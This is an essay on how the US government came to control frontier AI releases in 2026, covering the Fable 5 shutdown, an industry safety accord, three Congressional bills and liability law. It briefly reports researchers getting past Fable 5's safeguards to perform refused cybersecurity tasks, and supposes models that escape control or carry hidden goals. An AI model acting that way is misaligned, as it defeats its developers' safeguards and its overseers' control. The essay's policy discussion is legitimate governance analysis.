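Formally, American developers can release a model without anyone's permission and without showing the government anything. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, with the help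 of classified tests of their hacking ability. Nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, the government made Anthropic take two models offline. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. As Fortune (2026) reported, the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

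Anthropic and the government disagree about what led to the order. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*, Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the problem. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that another official said the government had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate.

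Anthropic argued that other models on the market could already do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. If they were right, switching off Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, because they could use another model. The government may have had evidence that it could not publish, but outsiders cannot tell. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. In return, it had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use. It had to satisfy the Commerce Department, but nobody outside knows what standard it had to meet.

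OpenAI faced the same expectations before its next launch. On 26 June, at the administration's request, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers. The company objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The administration cleared a wider release in July. That month a White House official denied that the government approves releases, while CNBC reported that the government had begun to decide which organisations got early access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

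The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a process is not really voluntary if companies have just seen what happens to one that displeases the government. That seems right, since a developer could still legally release a model without showing it to anyone, but after June it would be taking a large risk. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but still had not published it in October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

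Some people who want pre-release approval dislike this version of it. The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, favours a review limited to the biggest models from the leading companies, with formal procedures that officials would find hard to abuse. The Center for American Progress fears, for example, that a president could let one political party use a new model before an election and keep it from the other, or delay a company's model to help a competitor in which his family had invested. Nobody outside would know, because the government does not have to give reasons.

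Others object to any such review. When the press first reported the plan, the James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, complained that the administration was rebuilding something like the previous president's AI policy, and that agencies would in effect have to approve each release. An article in War on the Rocks responds to the common worry that industry or politicians would capture an AI regulator. It argues that without one, the public already depends on unvalidated claims from private companies. This is a good reason to want some kind of institution, but the events of June also show how much damage officials can do when they can stop a release without having to explain why.

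The Atlantic Council's article proposes that the government also bear a burden of proof. Before suspending a model that people were already using, it would have to document its evidence of broad and continuing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. These rules would have suited the Fable 5 dispute, where the government knew what the researchers had found and could have described at least some of it. They would work less well against a danger that builds up without visible harm, because the model would return after 30 days if officials had no new evidence.

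Meanwhile, the administration has asked companies to check themselves. In late September, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord that he called "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee read the results. On 3 December, the companies and the White House agreed that the auditors would be hired by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports January deadlines for the control standards and board reviews.

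Under the accord, a company has to convince its directors, who answer to its shareholders, and an auditor it hired. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the agreement is nonbinding, so a company that fails breaks no law. Still, an auditor might find problems that staff had missed or kept quiet about. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate that voluntary measures reach only as far as companies allow. They asked for mandatory audits and government standards.

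### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three ways to put government control of AI releases into law. None has passed. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the main differences:

| Bill | Who would test models | What could stop a release |
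|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | A government order, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Lack of approval from the regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet the government's safety standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary |

MONITOR comes closest to what Akash Wasil asked for in 2023. A developer would need approval before releasing a model, so the model would stay off the market if nobody presented evidence. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the administration's current practice official. It could also improve on that practice if the regulator had to publish its standard and explain its refusals.

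Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to act to stop a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the first version, which Obernolte's office announced in July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have overridden some new state laws on audits and incident reports. Trahan has since revised the bill and dropped that part, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new text.

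The difference between these defaults would matter most if the regulator were short of staff. Suppose it could examine 10 models a year and companies finished 30. If release required approval, the other 20 would wait, whether safe or dangerous. If companies could release models unless the government objected, those 20 would go out unexamined, as new drugs could before 1962 if officials missed their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the general point that a developer's proposed mandatory tests would bind only as far as the responsible agency could keep up. That agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was short of money and had no confirmed director when the Atlantic Council wrote about it.

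SAFE would step in earlier in development, with its evaluators testing a model before the company used it internally as well as before it went on sale. A rule that applied only to release would come too late to prevent loss of control if a model escaped, or helped to build a more dangerous successor, before any customer used it. The bill would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Its great weakness is timing, since the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

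Critics of requiring approval before release have good reasons to worry even about a well-written law, and delay is only one of them. Officials would get the power to decide who may publish a tool that people use to write and to look for information, and American courts might treat some of those decisions as restrictions on speech. The regulator would also face the problem Cotra describes. If it approved whatever passed the existing tests, companies could cite its approval as proof that their models were safe, even though nobody had established that they were.

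The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for the few models that could do irreversible damage, and the drawbacks are also easiest to limit for those models. About six American companies build them. A law that covered only these companies' most capable systems, with a published standard, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, would avoid most of the harm that critics expect, but it would not solve the problem of measurement.

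### Paying for the damage afterwards

Under liability law, companies can release a model without first showing anything to anyone, but they may later be held responsible for harm it causes. How much this threat worries them depends on what an injured person has to prove.

The strict liability rules in the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) make an injured person's case easier to prove. Suppose the grid company's system causes a blackout, and a patient is injured when her medical machine at home stops working. She must still prove that the system was defective, that she was hurt, and that the defect caused her injury. She would have little hope of proving this alone, because the company holds all the records.

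Under the directive, if she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its records of the two overrides. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the system was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the system broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect or its effects would be excessively difficult for her, she only has to show that they are likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions.

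These rules give a company a reason to keep good records and investigate odd behaviour, because it may need the evidence later. But in most cases a company escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it sold the product, although countries can remove this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer could argue that nobody knew how to find a hidden goal in a model. That argument would be stronger the less scientists understood about AI, and if it succeeded, the patient would bear the loss.

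Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes strict liability for AI systems that combine great intelligence, wide-ranging abilities and the power to act on their own. Everyone responsible for such a system would have to pay for the harm it did, however careful they had been. Developers of weaker or narrower systems could qualify for lighter rules. A developer would therefore gain by showing that its system lacked this combination, which is easier than showing that a system with it is safe.

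SAFE would similarly make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. As the Institute for Security and Technology observes, such liability would make a company take its other duties seriously, but legislators still have to turn the principle into a workable rule.

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it owns, or pay anything after a catastrophe that destroys the courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that when an AI system does limited damage in a way that could easily have been much worse, courts add punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster. Suppose a model escapes and does $10 million of damage, and the same escape had a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. The company would pay the $10 million plus $1 billion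 in punitive damages. It would pay for the risk while it still could, and other developers would have a reason to avoid the same mistake.

Weil's proposal works only if AI fails in small ways before it fails in large ones. A court would also have to settle on a probability, such as 1 in 1,000. If one expert witness put it at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages could be $10 billion or $100 million.
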